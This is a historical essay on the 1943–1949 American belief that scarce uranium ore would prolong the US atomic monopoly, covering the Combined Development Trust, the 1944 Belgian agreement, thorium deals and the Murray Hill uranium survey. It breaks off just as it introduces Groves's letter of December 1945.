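# The belief that scarce uranium would prolong the American atomic monopoly, 1943–1949

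## Why uranium ore looked like the limit on atomic bombs

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded a plutonium bomb. Many American officials had expected the monopoly to last years longer, and one of their main reasons was the supply of uranium ore, the raw material for atomic bombs. Nearly all the rich ore then known lay in countries friendly to the United States and Britain. The two governments set about buying it in 1943, and after June 1944 they did so through a joint body called the Combined Development Trust (the Trust). The scarcity premise is the belief that the Soviet Union could not obtain enough usable uranium to build atomic bombs soon. It was wrong, though not foolish, and the reasons it failed bear on how long a country can hold off a rival by withholding something the rival needs, a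 question that has come up again with the chips used to train AI models.

### From ore to plutonium

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element that differ in weight. About one atom in 140, or 0.7%, is uranium-235, and almost all the rest are uranium-238. A neutron that strikes a uranium-235 nucleus can split it. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Uranium-238 cannot sustain a chain reaction, so a lump of natural uranium does not explode, however large it is. A bomb requires material made up mostly of atoms that fission easily, and in the 1940s there were two ways to get it.

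There were two ways to get bomb material from natural uranium. One was to extract the uranium-235. The isotopes behave alike chemically, so the separation plants had to sort atoms by a weight difference of about one per cent. A ton of natural uranium contains about seven kilograms of uranium-235, and the wartime American plants fell well short of recovering all of it. The other way was to put natural uranium into a reactor and let its uranium-235 fission slowly. Uranium-238 absorbs some of the neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 within days. Plutonium can also be used in a bomb, and because it is a different element from uranium, chemists can dissolve the spent fuel and separate it out. The Nagasaki bomb and the first Soviet bomb both used plutonium.

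Both routes require uranium. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which a State Department committee wrote in 1946 as a plan for international control of atomic energy, emphasized this. It argued that control would be vastly more difficult if clay or iron could yield atomic energy, but that uranium is the only natural substance that can maintain a chain reaction. Thorium, a somewhat more common metal, can serve as raw material for a bomb only when a fairly substantial amount of uranium is available to start the process.

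Uranium ore must go through several industrial steps before it can be used in a bomb. A mill first crushes the ore and dissolves out the uranium to produce uranium oxide (U3O8), the concentrate in which governments traded and counted uranium. A ton of the oxide holds about 0.85 ton of uranium. Few plants could do even this first step in the late 1930s. One was at Port Hope, on the Canadian shore of Lake Ontario (Andrews, Andrews and Mason, 2021, *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research*). Chemists then turn the oxide into a fluoride and heat it with magnesium or calcium, which removes the fluorine and leaves metal. The metal must be extremely pure because boron and a few other elements absorb neutrons so strongly that minute traces can stop the chain reaction, as the American intelligence analyst Henry Lowenhaupt explained in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*.

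Workers seal the uranium metal in aluminium cans and load it into a production reactor, which makes plutonium for bombs. The first large one was the B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, finished in September 1944. The Department of Energy's *B Reactor* describes a 1,200-ton graphite block with 2,004 tubes running through it, cooled by 75,000 gallons of river water a minute. According to the Nuclear Museum, a can of fuel spent about 100 days in the reactor, then about 90 days under water while its most intense radioactivity died down. Chemists then had to separate out the plutonium, which was hard because there was so little of it. *The Taming of Plutonium* (2021) gives its highest concentration in the irradiated uranium as 250–300 parts per million, and the chemists had to reduce the radioactive fission products to less than one part in ten million of the plutonium before anyone could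 safely handle it.

### How much uranium a bomb takes

American analysts in 1949 assumed that a Soviet reactor would yield between 200 and 400 grams of plutonium for each ton of uranium irradiated, Lowenhaupt reported. The Hanford concentrations fall inside that range, since 250 parts per million is 250 grams in a metric ton. An early plutonium bomb used about 6 kilograms. At the better yield, one bomb needs the plutonium from

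6,000 g ÷ 400 g per ton = 15 tons of uranium,

and at the poorer yield

6,000 g ÷ 200 g per ton = 30 tons.

In oxide that is roughly 18 to 35 tons, before any losses in the mill and the metal works.

A country with only 30 tons of uranium could not make a bomb using a reactor of the Hanford kind. So few atoms of natural uranium fission readily that the chain reaction dies out unless the builder surrounds the uranium with a moderator and makes the whole assembly big enough that few neutrons escape through its sides. A moderator is a material, such as graphite, that slows neutrons down and so makes uranium-235 more likely to catch them. The reactor is critical when each fission releases enough neutrons to keep the reaction going. It then needs still more fuel, spread through many cooled tubes, to run at high power and make plutonium at a useful rate. The B Reactor at Hanford held 200 tons of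 uranium when full.

The first bomb requires by far the most uranium, because the builder must have about 200 tons of pure metal, or 235 tons of oxide, before the reactor can run as designed. At 200–400 grams of plutonium a ton, this first loading eventually contains 40 to 80 kilograms, enough for about seven to thirteen bombs. Each further bomb takes another 15 to 30 tons of uranium, and an arsenal of a hundred would take 1,500 to 3,000 tons in all. The American estimators in 1949 thought the Soviet Union might be aiming at two reactors of the Hanford type, which together would use about 500 tons of uranium a year, plus 200 tons for the first loading. (The B Reactor's figure would put the first loading of two such reactors nearer 400 tons.) At the yield the estimators assumed, 500 tons a year would produce 100 to 200 kilograms of plutonium, or about seventeen to thirty-three bombs annually.

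A reactor that used heavy water instead of graphite could start with much less uranium, because heavy water wastes fewer neutrons. In heavy water, a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary one. The small Canadian reactor ZEEP went critical in September 1945 with 3.5 tons of uranium metal and 5 tons of heavy water, according to Andrews and colleagues. But ZEEP was built to produce almost no power, and so almost no plutonium. The larger Canadian reactor NRX, designed for 10 megawatts against the B Reactor's 250, was to make 7 grams of plutonium a day. At that rate, 6 kilograms would take two years and four months. Heavy water was also scarce. In March 1940 nearly the whole world supply came to 185 litres, and ZEEP alone used about 24 times that. A country short of uranium could therefore use less, but it would need another scarce material and would have to wait longer for its plutonium.

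"Not enough uranium" can mean two things. A country that cannot gather a couple of hundred tons will struggle to make any plutonium bomb soon. One that can gather five hundred tons but not five thousand will get its first bomb, but its arsenal will then grow slowly. Wartime and post-war officials did not always say which shortage they meant.

### Why uranium seemed rare

Until 1939 hardly anyone wanted uranium. It was used to colour glass and pottery, but was otherwise mostly a by-product of extracting radium, the intensely radioactive element that forms as uranium decays. Radium was used to treat cancers and light watch dials, and it was scarce. Ores typically hold one part of radium to three million of uranium (Mellor, 2021, *Soviet uranium boosters*), so each gram of radium came with three tons of uranium that had little market. A handful of mines could meet the world's demand for radium,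 and middling uranium deposits were not worth mining.

The best of those mines was Shinkolobwe, in the Belgian Congo, the richest known uranium deposit on earth. The company Union Minière du Haut Katanga worked it for pitchblende, a dense black uranium mineral. One year's production from the Congo, 1,021 tons of unusually rich ore, contained 695.6 tons of uranium oxide, a grade of 68%. Radium made the mine very profitable until the market weakened in the 1930s. According to the National Park Service's *Staten Island Warehouse*, the mine then fell into disrepair and flooded, and Union Minière's director, Edgar Sengier, decided that it was not worth clearing. Union Minière later supplied about two-thirds of the uranium acquired by the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme.

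Canada's ore came from the shore of Great Bear Lake, close to the Arctic Circle, where the Eldorado company mined pitchblende for radium and shipped it to the refinery at Port Hope. Uranium oxide was again a by-product. Eldorado shut the mine in July 1940, when the war made it hard to supply, and reopened it in August 1942 only because American orders for the oxide had begun arriving. The Belgian and Canadian producers had shared most of the pre-war market. Apart from exceptional lots like the one above, ore from either country contained about 1–2% uranium.

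The third source was Jáchymov (Joachimsthal in German), the old silver town in Czechoslovakia whose pitchblende had given Marie and Pierre Curie their radium. Contemporary accounts put its prewar output at only 15 to 20 tons of uranium oxide annually, about enough for one bomb. Observers believed it had far less ore left than the Congo or Canada. Poorer deposits were known elsewhere. The plateau country of Colorado had carnotite, a yellow uranium mineral that miners dug mainly for its vanadium, and there were smaller deposits in India, Madagascar and Soviet Central Asia.

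In 1943, this map showed three important sources of uranium. According to a history of Czech uranium from the Historical Association, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, controlled two of them by the end of that year, and only Jáchymov, then in German hands, was out of his reach. But the map showed only where radium had been mined profitably. It left out deposits too poor or too remote to compete with Shinkolobwe in a small market, as well as areas nobody had searched.

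### Ore, reserves and ordinary rock

Uranium is not a rare element. The World Nuclear Association's *Supply of Uranium*, an industry reference, calls it roughly as common as tin or zinc. It averages 2.8 parts per million in the continental crust and 3 to 5 in granite. At the crustal average, a cubic kilometre of ordinary rock contains more than 7,000 tons of uranium, several times what the hundred-bomb arsenal above would need. Nobody mines ordinary rock for uranium because miners would have to dig, crush and treat too much of it. The table shows how much rock it takes to supply the 15 to 30 tons of uranium needed for one plutonium bomb, assuming the mill loses none of the uranium.

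| Rock | Uranium content | Rock needed for one bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional Congo ore | about 58% (68% oxide) | 26–52 tons |
| Upper end of usual Congo and Canadian ore | 2% | 750–1,500 tons |
| Lower end of usual Congo and Canadian ore | 1% | 1,500–3,000 tons |
| Low-grade ore, in present usage | 0.1% | 15,000–30,000 tons |
| Very low-grade ore, such as Namibia mines today | 0.01% | 150,000–300,000 tons |
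| Granite | 0.0004% | about 4–8 million tons |

Mining thirty thousand tons of rock for one bomb is a great deal of work, but a mine of that size is not unusual. Gold miners routinely worked ore that held about a fifth of an ounce (six grams) of gold per ton, a lower concentration than that of the uranium in every row of the table except the last. With poor ore, the harder problem is often extracting the uranium chemically. According to the World Nuclear Association, rock containing less than about 0.1% uranium counts as ore only if the uranium is in a mineral that dissolves readily in sulphuric acid or sodium carbonate.

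Much of the trouble with the scarcity premise lies in the word "ore", which means rock from which someone can extract the metal at a profit. Reserves are the part of the ore that geologists have found, measured and judged worth mining, so they grow when the price rises, when the chemistry improves, or when people go looking. The world has mined about 3.3 million tonnes of uranium since 1945, and in 2023 it still had 5.9 million tonnes of identified resources that miners could recover at a cost of up to $130 a kilogram. Reserve estimates in 1943 included hardly any of this uranium.

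Those millions of tonnes took eighty years of prospecting to find, whereas the American monopoly lasted only a few years, and uranium not found and mined until 1960 could not be used in a bomb in 1949. The abundance of uranium in the crust therefore does not by itself refute the premise. It does show that pre-war reserves were a poor guide to how much a determined government could get, because they reflected what a radium company would pay for. Ore was a small part of a bomb's total cost, so a government that wanted the bomb could pay many times the commercial price for ore without adding much to the total.

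### The premise as a chain of claims

Officials seldom set the scarcity premise out in full. It combines five claims, and later sections test each of them against what happened:

1. The uranium ore already known is most of the ore there is, at least of the kind worth having.
2. The United States and Britain can control that ore.
3. The Soviet Union has little of its own.
4. Poor ore is not a practicable substitute for rich ore.
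5. The Soviet bomb is therefore many years away.

None of these assumptions was absurd in 1943. Uranium can be detected by its radioactivity, so half a century of prospecting for radium might well have found the great deposits. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* repeated the authorities' view that uranium and thorium occur in high concentrations only under very special geological conditions, though it also said that many more sources would clearly be found. Allied companies owned the Congo and Canadian mines, and the Soviet Union's pre-war mines had produced little. As for poor ore, Groves, writing in December 1945 as chairman of the Trust, judged that Soviet raw materials could probably not be made available "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". That was a major qualification, because Stalin's government might well disregard cost.

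Some Manhattan Project scientists rejected this reasoning before any bomb had exploded. In June 1945, a group in Chicago under the physicist James Franck sent the Secretary of War a memorandum, the Franck Report (1945), arguing that a monopoly on raw materials could not keep other countries from building the bomb. The report acknowledged that the West controlled the largest known deposits but noted that it did not control the old mines in Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union was also already mining radium on its own territory, and it covered a fifth of the earth's land. The group judged the chance that so large a country had no large reserves "too small to serve as a basis for security". They guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start.

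The Franck Report made a good argument, based on geography rather than secret intelligence, against the claim that the Soviet Union had little uranium. The argument is weaker on timing, because a country can be nearly certain to have uranium somewhere and still take a decade to find it, build a road to it and learn to process it. The report did not estimate how long this would take, so an official who accepted all of it could still have believed in a long monopoly.

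A shortage of ore could delay the Soviet bomb by many years only if the Soviet Union could not mine, seize or import enough uranium to fill one production reactor. Soviet reserves could be much smaller than the Congo's and still be large enough for that. The West could therefore own nearly all the world's rich ore and still not delay the first Soviet bomb by much if the Soviet Union obtained a few hundred tons of uranium elsewhere.

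## The Combined Development Trust and the purchase of the world's known ore

The United States and Britain bought uranium ore to supply the Manhattan Project's plants and because Groves wanted to keep it out of other hands, above all Soviet ones. Ore shipped to New York served both purposes. Officials seldom recorded which mattered more, but the terms they sought give a better indication. Requests for a particular tonnage, grade and delivery date suggest that they wanted ore for the plants, while requests for options and export bans suggest that they wanted to deny it to rivals, which they could do even if the ore stayed in the ground.

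### The ore on Staten Island

The first large lot of Congo ore reached the United States before the American government wanted it. In 1939 Sengier, Union Minière's director, visited London, where British scientists warned him what might follow if the Germans got hold of Shinkolobwe's uranium. The British and the French both offered to buy it, and Sengier realized that it was now worth more than potters would pay for it. In the autumn of 1940, with Belgium occupied and the Congo possibly next, he shipped about 1,200 tons of ore, half of the mine's stores according to the National Park Service, to New York and stored it in a warehouse on Staten Island. He was too late to save the uranium compounds at the company's Belgian refinery, which the Germans seized.

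The drums stood on Staten Island for about two years. When a State Department official approached Sengier after Pearl Harbor about buying cobalt, Sengier tried without success to interest the government in his uranium instead. The sale came about almost by accident, when Lieutenant Colonel Kenneth Nichols, second in command of the Manhattan Project, heard that Sengier had applied in the autumn of 1942 for a licence to ship some of the ore to Canada. Nichols quickly arranged to buy the Staten Island ore and the stocks still in Africa.

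Summaries of the contracts that followed survive in the files of the U.S. Department of Energy. The seller in each contract was African Metals, Union Minière's New York subsidiary. The table lists the main lots of ore, including later additions, and the amount of oxide in each, calculated from the stated grades. A short ton is 2,000 pounds.

| Contract | Ore bought | Oxide in it (short tons) |
|---|---|---|
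| December 1942 | 2,100 short tons at 65%; 1,000 at 20% | about 1,565 |
| Spring 1943 | 280 short tons at 70% | about 195 |
| May 1943 | 530 short tons at 65%; 1,075 at 20%; 10,250 at 10%; 2,000 at 6% | about 1,705 |
| December 1943 | 12,000 short tons at 2.7% | about 325 |
| December 1943 | 200–250 short tons at 50–60%; 275 at 20% | about 155–205 |

That comes to roughly 4,000 short tons of oxide, less whatever was lost when the enemy sank two ships. The Manhattan Project's original target, set in 1942, was 1,700 short tons by the middle of 1944, and the first contract alone nearly covered it.

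These purchases look as if they were meant to supply a plant. They were for specified grades and delivery dates, and they ranged from the best ore in the world to rock containing 2.7% oxide, which was close to waste by Shinkolobwe's standards. The one early sign that the government also wanted to keep ore from others is that in May 1943 it obtained prior rights to buy any similar material already mined and stored in the Congo. But those rights would also have helped to supply a plant, so these documents alone are weak evidence that denial was a motive in 1943.

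The contracts also show how recently uranium had become valuable. For one lot in 1943 the government paid $1.045 a pound for 85% of the oxide and $12 a milligram for the radium. A long ton (2,240 pounds) of that 70% ore held 1,568 pounds of oxide, so the uranium in it cost

1,568 × 0.85 × $1.045 = about $1,390.

The ore contained about one milligram of radium for every 7.6 pounds of oxide, or 206 milligrams a ton, and so the radium cost

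206 × $12 = about $2,470.

The atomic bomb project was still paying more for the radium in a ton of ore than for the uranium. In most of the other contracts, it avoided paying for the radium by letting African Metals keep title to it and extracting it for the company as part of the deal.

By the end of 1946 the Manhattan Project had acquired about 10,000 short tons of uranium oxide. The Congo supplied 68.3% of it, the Colorado Plateau 13.2% and Canada 11.1%. The remaining 7.3% came from miscellaneous sources, including stocks that an American mission had recovered in Europe. Well over half of the Congo ore came under contracts that the United States had made on its own by the end of 1943, before the Trust existed, and the wartime bombs did not depend on the Trust.

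### A trust with two beneficiaries

The early contracts mostly covered ore that Union Minière had already mined, plus what it could dig from an open cut at the surface. The deep workings at Shinkolobwe were still flooded. Once the war ended, the company could pump them out and sell the ore to anyone, a problem Groves took up in 1943 and 1944. It seemed solvable to him only because he thought there were so few places to control. *The secret search for uranium in Cold War Morocco*, in Physics Today, reports that geologists considered exploitable uranium rare enough to justify trying to control all of it.

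The United States could not easily do this alone. The Belgian government was in exile in London, British shareholders held a large minority stake in Union Minière, and much of the other promising ground lay inside the British Empire. Roosevelt and Churchill had already created a joint body for atomic affairs, the Combined Policy Committee, in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Canada also sat on it. On 13 June 1944 they set up the Combined Development Trust under the Committee.

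The Combined Development Trust was a trust in the ordinary legal sense, in which trustees hold title to property and must manage it for someone else's benefit. Its trustees held uranium and thorium for the American and British governments jointly, and each government paid half the cost. The trustees took their orders from the Combined Policy Committee, which could appoint and dismiss them. The arrangement suited a secret project because it needed no act of Congress or Parliament and no entry in a public company register. The Trust operated outside the territory ruled by the two governments and the Dominions. Britain undertook to do the work itself inside the British Empire, and the United States undertook to do the same in American territory.

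Groves chaired the six trustees, and the other two Americans were the geologist Charles Leith and the insurance executive George Harrison. Sir Charles Hambro, a banker who ran Britain's raw materials mission in Washington, and Frank Lee, a Treasury official, represented Britain, and the mining engineer George Bateman represented Canada. Because Groves ran both the project that used the ore and the body that bought it, he could easily pursue both aims at once, and the two are hard for anyone else to tell apart.

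The Trust's funding was unusual even by the standards of the Manhattan Project. Between 1944 and 1947, when he left the Trust, Groves paid $37.5 million into a special account outside the usual auditing and controls. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes it as Groves's personal bank account and attributes the arrangement to a wish to avoid oversight by Congress. The sum was less than 2% of the cost of the wartime bomb programme. Cornering the known uranium of the non-Soviet world cost much less than separating isotopes.

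### The agreement with Belgium

The Trust dealt first with Shinkolobwe. Negotiations with the Belgians continued in London through the summer of 1944 and ended in a secret exchange of letters dated 26 September, a few weeks after the liberation of Brussels. In *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs to the American Ambassador*, Paul-Henri Spaak (1944) enclosed a ten-clause memorandum and proposed that his letter and the ambassador's reply together bind the three governments.

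In the first clause Belgium agreed to the principle that all uranium and thorium ores, "wherever located", should come under effective control for the protection of civilization, during and after the war. It promised to exercise that control in its own territory.

Under clauses 2 to 4, African Metals was to deliver ore and concentrates containing approximately 3,440,000 pounds (1,720 short tons) of uranium oxide, or about 1,320 metric tons of uranium, to the Trust. The Belgian government undertook to ensure delivery, and the American and British governments undertook to ensure that the Trust accepted the material. This was enough uranium to fill a Hanford-type reactor six times or, at the yields American analysts later assumed for Soviet reactors, to produce between 44 and 88 plutonium bombs.

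The memorandum left the price to the commercial contract. At the $1.05 to $1.40 a pound that African Metals had received under its 1943 contracts, 3.44 million pounds of oxide would have cost $3.6 million to $4.8 million, excluding the expense of reopening the mine.

In Clause 5, the two governments agreed to help Union Minière obtain whatever materials the parties thought necessary for "the reopening and development of the mine". In 1944 a private company in central Africa could not simply order pumps and excavators from America, because war production had priority for both the equipment and the ships. The governments' promise was therefore valuable to Sengier, who had once judged the flooded mine not worth clearing.

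Clause 6 gave the United States and Britain the right of first refusal over all uranium and thorium ores from the Congo. This right was to last until the contract was completed and for ten years afterward, which in practice meant until the mid-1950s. Belgium could keep reasonable quantities for its own scientific research and for industrial uses other than as a source of energy, and clause 7 required it to control the ore it kept. Clause 8 required Belgium to use its best endeavours during the same period to supply whatever ore the two governments needed for military and strategic purposes.

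In return, the Americans and British agreed in clause 9 that if they decided to use Congo ore to generate energy commercially, they would admit Belgium to the business "on equitable terms". Belgium had to consult both governments and obtain their agreement before using the ore that way itself. The exchange was lopsided, and it became more so in August 1946, when Congress passed the McMahon Act. The act forbade sharing most atomic information with any foreign country, which made it very difficult to give Belgium the share in a future industry that it had in effect accepted in partial exchange for its uranium.

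The last clause made the agreement a military secret. The U.S. State Department first published it in 1967, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, Diplomatic Papers, 1944, General*. But information about the Trust reached Stalin through espionage, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Donald Maclean, a diplomat at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948, was a Soviet agent.

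The agreement was meant both to supply American plants and to deny ore to others, and its clauses divide fairly cleanly between these aims. The 3.44 million pounds and the promise of mining equipment were for American plants, mostly those of the post-war years, since nobody could drain a mine, dig the ore, ship it across the Atlantic and turn it into plutonium by August 1945. The ten-year right of first refusal and the veto over Belgian energy use went well beyond what any plant then running could have needed. A buyer worried only about its own supply would have asked for more tonnage or a longer contract, and would have cared little what Belgium did with the rest.

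Later purchases from the same company fit this reading. In December 1945 Groves reported two further contracts with African Metals. The company had insisted on a gold clause, which ties a price to the value of gold to protect the seller if the buyer's currency falls, but American law did not allow one. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, the trustees therefore gave African Metals a gold clause on the British half of the price and a 15% premium on the American half. Groves also told the committee that he hoped the Congo deposits would be exhausted at the end of ten years. Mining them out would keep the ore from other countries, because none would be left when the right of first refusal expired and all the ore mined before then would have gone to American or British stockpiles.

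The plan was sound for Shinkolobwe, but it treated the supply of rich ore as fixed. Other governments would be looking for their own uranium during the ten years the plan needed.

### Thorium, Portugal, Sweden and South Africa

At the same December meeting Groves described the Trust's policy as trying to secure exclusive control of all deposits and supplies. Because the committee had several new members, he asked it to restate the policy. Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, saw no alternative until there was a wider international arrangement with adequate assurances from other powers, and the others agreed. This is the clearest official statement that denying ore to others was an aim in itself. The day before, however, Groves had written to Patterson that there was "no possibility" of complete commercial and political control of the world's uranium and thorium. He presumably still supported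 the policy because he thought controlling most of the supply would be enough. His survey put 97% of current uranium output in the hands of the Trust's countries.

Much of the Trust's effort outside the Congo went into securing thorium, which comes from monazite, a heavy mineral found in beach sands. A reactor can turn thorium into uranium-233, which can be used in a bomb, but no American plant was making bomb material this way, so the thorium purchases can hardly have been meant to supply American bomb production.

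The richest monazite beaches were in Travancore, a princely state at the southern tip of India. British officials negotiated with its government, and by December 1945 mining had stopped and the British had secured full control over the export of monazite and its products. The halt in mining suggests that the aim was to control the supply rather than increase it. This control did not last. Travancore's rulers wanted a processing industry in return for their sand and would sell only limited amounts. After independence in 1947, the Indian government took charge of atomic minerals and did not want to export them raw.

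Brazil also had monazite sands, and in July 1945 its government secretly agreed to sell them to the United States for renewable three-year terms. Five months later Groves reported that the time had come "to make some purchases of material from Brazil". The delay suggests that the United States was not short of thorium. It had wanted the exclusive right to buy the sand, and it made the purchases mainly to keep that right.

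The Netherlands Indies produced monazite as a by-product of tin mining. The Dutch government agreed in 1945 to keep its uranium and thorium from the Soviet Union, but such agreements depended on the signatory controlling the territory that held the minerals. Indonesian nationalists declared independence on 17 August of that year, and the Dutch spent the next four years fighting for the islands.

Portugal had modest amounts of uranium. In December 1945 Groves told the committee that the Trust was working to secure complete control of it, because the deposits were large enough for a country that controlled them to carry out extensive experimental work. He meant experiments by other countries, since American plants were by then handling thousands of tons of Congo ore and had little need of Portuguese mines. The advice Groves had just sent to Patterson assumed that 100 tons of material was a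 practicable minimum working stock for an atomic project. On that assumption, even a small deposit was dangerous if a rival controlled it. This also made the Trust's task very hard, since a rival had to find only one deposit that the Trust had missed.

In the summer of 1945 American and British diplomats asked the Swedish government for exclusive rights to buy its uranium. Sweden had no rich ore, but its oil shales held a great deal of uranium at low concentrations, and Groves credited it with 40% of the world's large lower-grade deposits that might come into commercial production early. The Swedes refused in September, a month after Hiroshima. They said they would keep the uranium under state control and did not mean to export it, but would not give foreign powers rights over it. This would keep the uranium from other countries nearly as well as a contract, so long as Sweden kept its word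 and stayed out of Soviet reach. But the Trust got no ore and no legal hold, and Sweden, a neutral state with industry, scientists and uranium, remained free to build a bomb of its own. Groves named Sweden, with Russia, as a country that might challenge the Trust's position in the near future.

The other 60% of those deposits lay in South Africa, where gold miners had been bringing uranium to the surface for decades and throwing it away with the crushed rock. Because South Africa was a Dominion, Britain could deal with a friendly government, which put uranium under state control. But the ore contained only a few hundredths of one per cent uranium, and chemists first had to find an economical way to extract it. The South Africans signed a supply contract in 1950, and their first plant opened in October 1952, three years after the first Soviet test.

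The Belgian, Brazilian and Dutch governments all made their bargains before the bombing of Hiroshima or within days of it, when few people outside the Manhattan Project knew what uranium could do. Afterwards every government with a deposit knew that it owned something important. At the December meeting Groves drew the committee's attention to a worldwide trend towards the nationalisation of uranium. The trend made exclusive foreign control much harder to buy. A state that nationalised its uranium might still keep it from the Soviet Union, but that decision now belonged to the state.

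The Trust could not bid for some ore, such as the output of Jáchymov, which Czechoslovakia promised to the Soviet Union by treaty in November 1945.

Jonathan Helmreich's *Gathering Rare Ores* (1986), the main diplomatic history of the subject, treats the effort from 1943 to 1954 as an attempt to monopolise the free world's uranium and thorium. The record of the Combined Policy Committee supports this interpretation for the period after June 1944, but the "free world" did not include the places where the Soviet Union was going to look for ore. The effort most affected friendly countries, which had few other places to buy. According to Physics Today, one of the first tasks of France's atomic energy commission, founded in October 1945, was to find a source of uranium. The richest mine on earth belonged to a company in neighbouring Belgium, and the Americans and British had first refusal of everything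 the mine produced.

### Dividing the ore with Britain

The Trust held its ore jointly for two governments, with no agreed rule for dividing it. This hardly mattered during the war. On 4 July 1945 the Combined Policy Committee allocated everything the Trust received to the United States, to make weapons against the common enemy. The British members pointed out that this would leave their country with no reserve. The committee agreed that the Trust should hold any surplus over wartime needs for later disposal.

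Japan surrendered six weeks later, which removed the basis for the rule. In early 1946 the British proposed to split all deliveries since the surrender equally, half to the United States and half to Britain and Canada together. They argued, in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*, that the ore should be divided according to who had paid for it, and Britain had paid half. They also warned that ore might run short as the three countries' programmes grew, and suggested studying how to use it more economically.

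The Americans objected to an equal split on practical grounds. Their reactors and separation plants were consuming uranium every day, whereas Britain had no plant that could use it and would have none for years, so an equal split would take ore from working plants and put it in storage. But Britain had no plants because the two countries had concentrated production in the United States under the Quebec Agreement, as a wartime division of labour. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* quotes the British recognition in that agreement of the heavy burden of production that had fallen on the Americans. In return, Britain had even let the United States specify the terms on which Britain might share in post-war industrial and commercial advantages.

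Britain could not easily catch up by asking the Americans for information, either. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943, Atomic Archive) promised complete exchange of information among the members of the Combined Policy Committee and their immediate technical advisers, but left the sharing of information about the design and running of large plants to ad hoc arrangements. After the war the Americans were reluctant to make any, and the McMahon Act then ruled them out. Ore was the only thing Britain still had that the Americans could not do without. During 1946 the two sides agreed to divide new deliveries equally, and uranium began to pile up in England.

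The new Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the Manhattan Project in January 1947, expected to need more ore than its half of the Congo's output and its domestic mines could provide. That year leading senators first learned of the Quebec Agreement, which required British consent before the United States could use an atomic bomb. They were furious about this requirement and nearly as unhappy about the ore in England. Britain urgently needed American economic aid, and some of them wanted to make the aid conditional on settling both matters.

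On 7 January 1948 the three governments reached a working arrangement known as the modus vivendi. The delegates recorded their acceptance in the minutes without signing a formal agreement. The United States would receive the whole of the Congo's output in 1948 and 1949, and could draw on the unallocated stocks in Britain if that proved too little. Britain gave up its right of consent over the use of the bomb, but kept enough uranium for its own programme and regained access to American technical information in a limited number of fields. The Trust continued as the Combined Development Agency.

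The need for ore drove this purchase, if one can call it a purchase. The United States and Britain were already denying the ore to everyone else, and they were arguing over which of them should use it. After four years of exclusive contracts, the United States had first call on the best uranium mine in the world and still had to press Britain, its closest ally, for more. The shortage was real, and it came from running several large reactors and the Oak Ridge separation plants together, far more than the one reactor a country needed for its first plutonium bomb. It would have been natural for Americans who lived with this shortage to suppose that a country without the Congo's ore must be much worse off.

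## The 1945 ore survey and the forecasts built on it

Americans who thought the Soviet Union must be short of ore had survey evidence to go on as well as their own shortage. From 1943 the Manhattan Project ran a secret survey of the world's uranium, and in December 1945 Groves set out the Trust's conclusions in a letter of ten numbered points. He was more careful than most people who have repeated the letter's figures, and he already included several of the best objections to the scarcity premise.

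### The Murray Hill survey

In February 1943 the Manhattan Project decided to learn as much as it could about the world's uranium and thorium. It gave the work to Union Carbide and Carbon, a chemical company that was already a main contractor at Oak Ridge. The company's vanadium subsidiary was also supplying the project with uranium from Colorado. Union Carbide formed another subsidiary, the Union Mines Development Corporation, to do the survey, and the government repaid its costs but paid no fee. In June the Army opened a New York office, the Murray Hill Area, to supervise Union Mines, and the survey usually goes by that office's name.

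Union Mines posed as a large international mining firm looking for tungsten, molybdenum and vanadium, according to Chenoweth's *Raw Materials Activities of the Manhattan Project on the Colorado Plateau* (1997). Its geologists could not write the word "uranium" even in secret reports, so they wrote S-37 for uranium minerals and SOQ for uranium oxide. Lieutenant Philip Leahy, who ran the Army's uranium office in Grand Junction, Colorado, worked two blocks from the company's field office but did not learn what the company was doing until after the war.

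The company's bibliographers searched about 67,000 volumes, more than half of them in foreign languages, for every recorded occurrence of uranium ore. Its field parties examined ground in 36 American states and more than 20 foreign countries. A research group improved the portable Geiger counters that let geologists estimate the uranium in a rock on the spot. The company's metallurgists began with the problem of concentrating Colorado carnotite and eventually worked on nearly every type of uranium ore in the world.

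According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the survey compiled information on more than fifty countries. If field parties reached only twenty-odd of them, the staff must have relied on print alone for some thirty. The Soviet Union was surely one of these, since American intelligence had no agents there and Stalin's government was not going to let American geologists examine its ore. The bibliographers could find what Russian geologists had published about radium before the war, but not what the Soviet government had since kept secret. Nothing had been published on the many regions that nobody had prospected, so the bibliographers could not tell whether a gap in the literature reflected secrecy or a lack of prospecting.

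Even a ground survey can miss a great deal, as the work on the Colorado Plateau shows. The plateau was the best-explored area in the whole survey. Union Mines did most of its field work there, and by February 1944 it had 48 geologists and engineers in eleven parties. From 3,000 samples and a few drill holes, they calculated that the plateau held about 4.1 million tons of ore averaging 0.20% oxide, or 16.5 million pounds of oxide. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1947 figure for American reserves was 4.4 million pounds, just over a quarter of that, apparently because it left out ore whose existence the geologists had only inferred.

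The Commission's geologists found the Union Mines reports extremely thorough, but the field parties had concentrated on the rock layers where earlier miners had found radium and vanadium, and the Army never approved the drilling they recommended. The field parties estimated that New Mexico held 9,240 pounds of uranium oxide. In 1950, prospectors found uranium near Grants, New Mexico, and the district later produced more uranium than any other in the country.

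The Manhattan Project's accounts were also evidence against the idea that poor ore could not replace rich ore. By January 1947 the project had bought nearly 2.7 million pounds of oxide from the Colorado Plateau, mostly recovered from the waste of vanadium mills, at an average of 77 cents a pound, compared with about $1.39 for oxide from the Congo. These prices understate the cost of using poor ore, because the vanadium industry had already paid to dig and crush it. Still, Groves's contractors had extracted well over a thousand tons of oxide from material that a radium company would have thrown away.

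### The letter of 3 December 1945

Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)*, wrote to Patterson, chairman of the Combined Policy Committee. He gave the share of the world's uranium that the Trust countries controlled for each of three kinds of supply.

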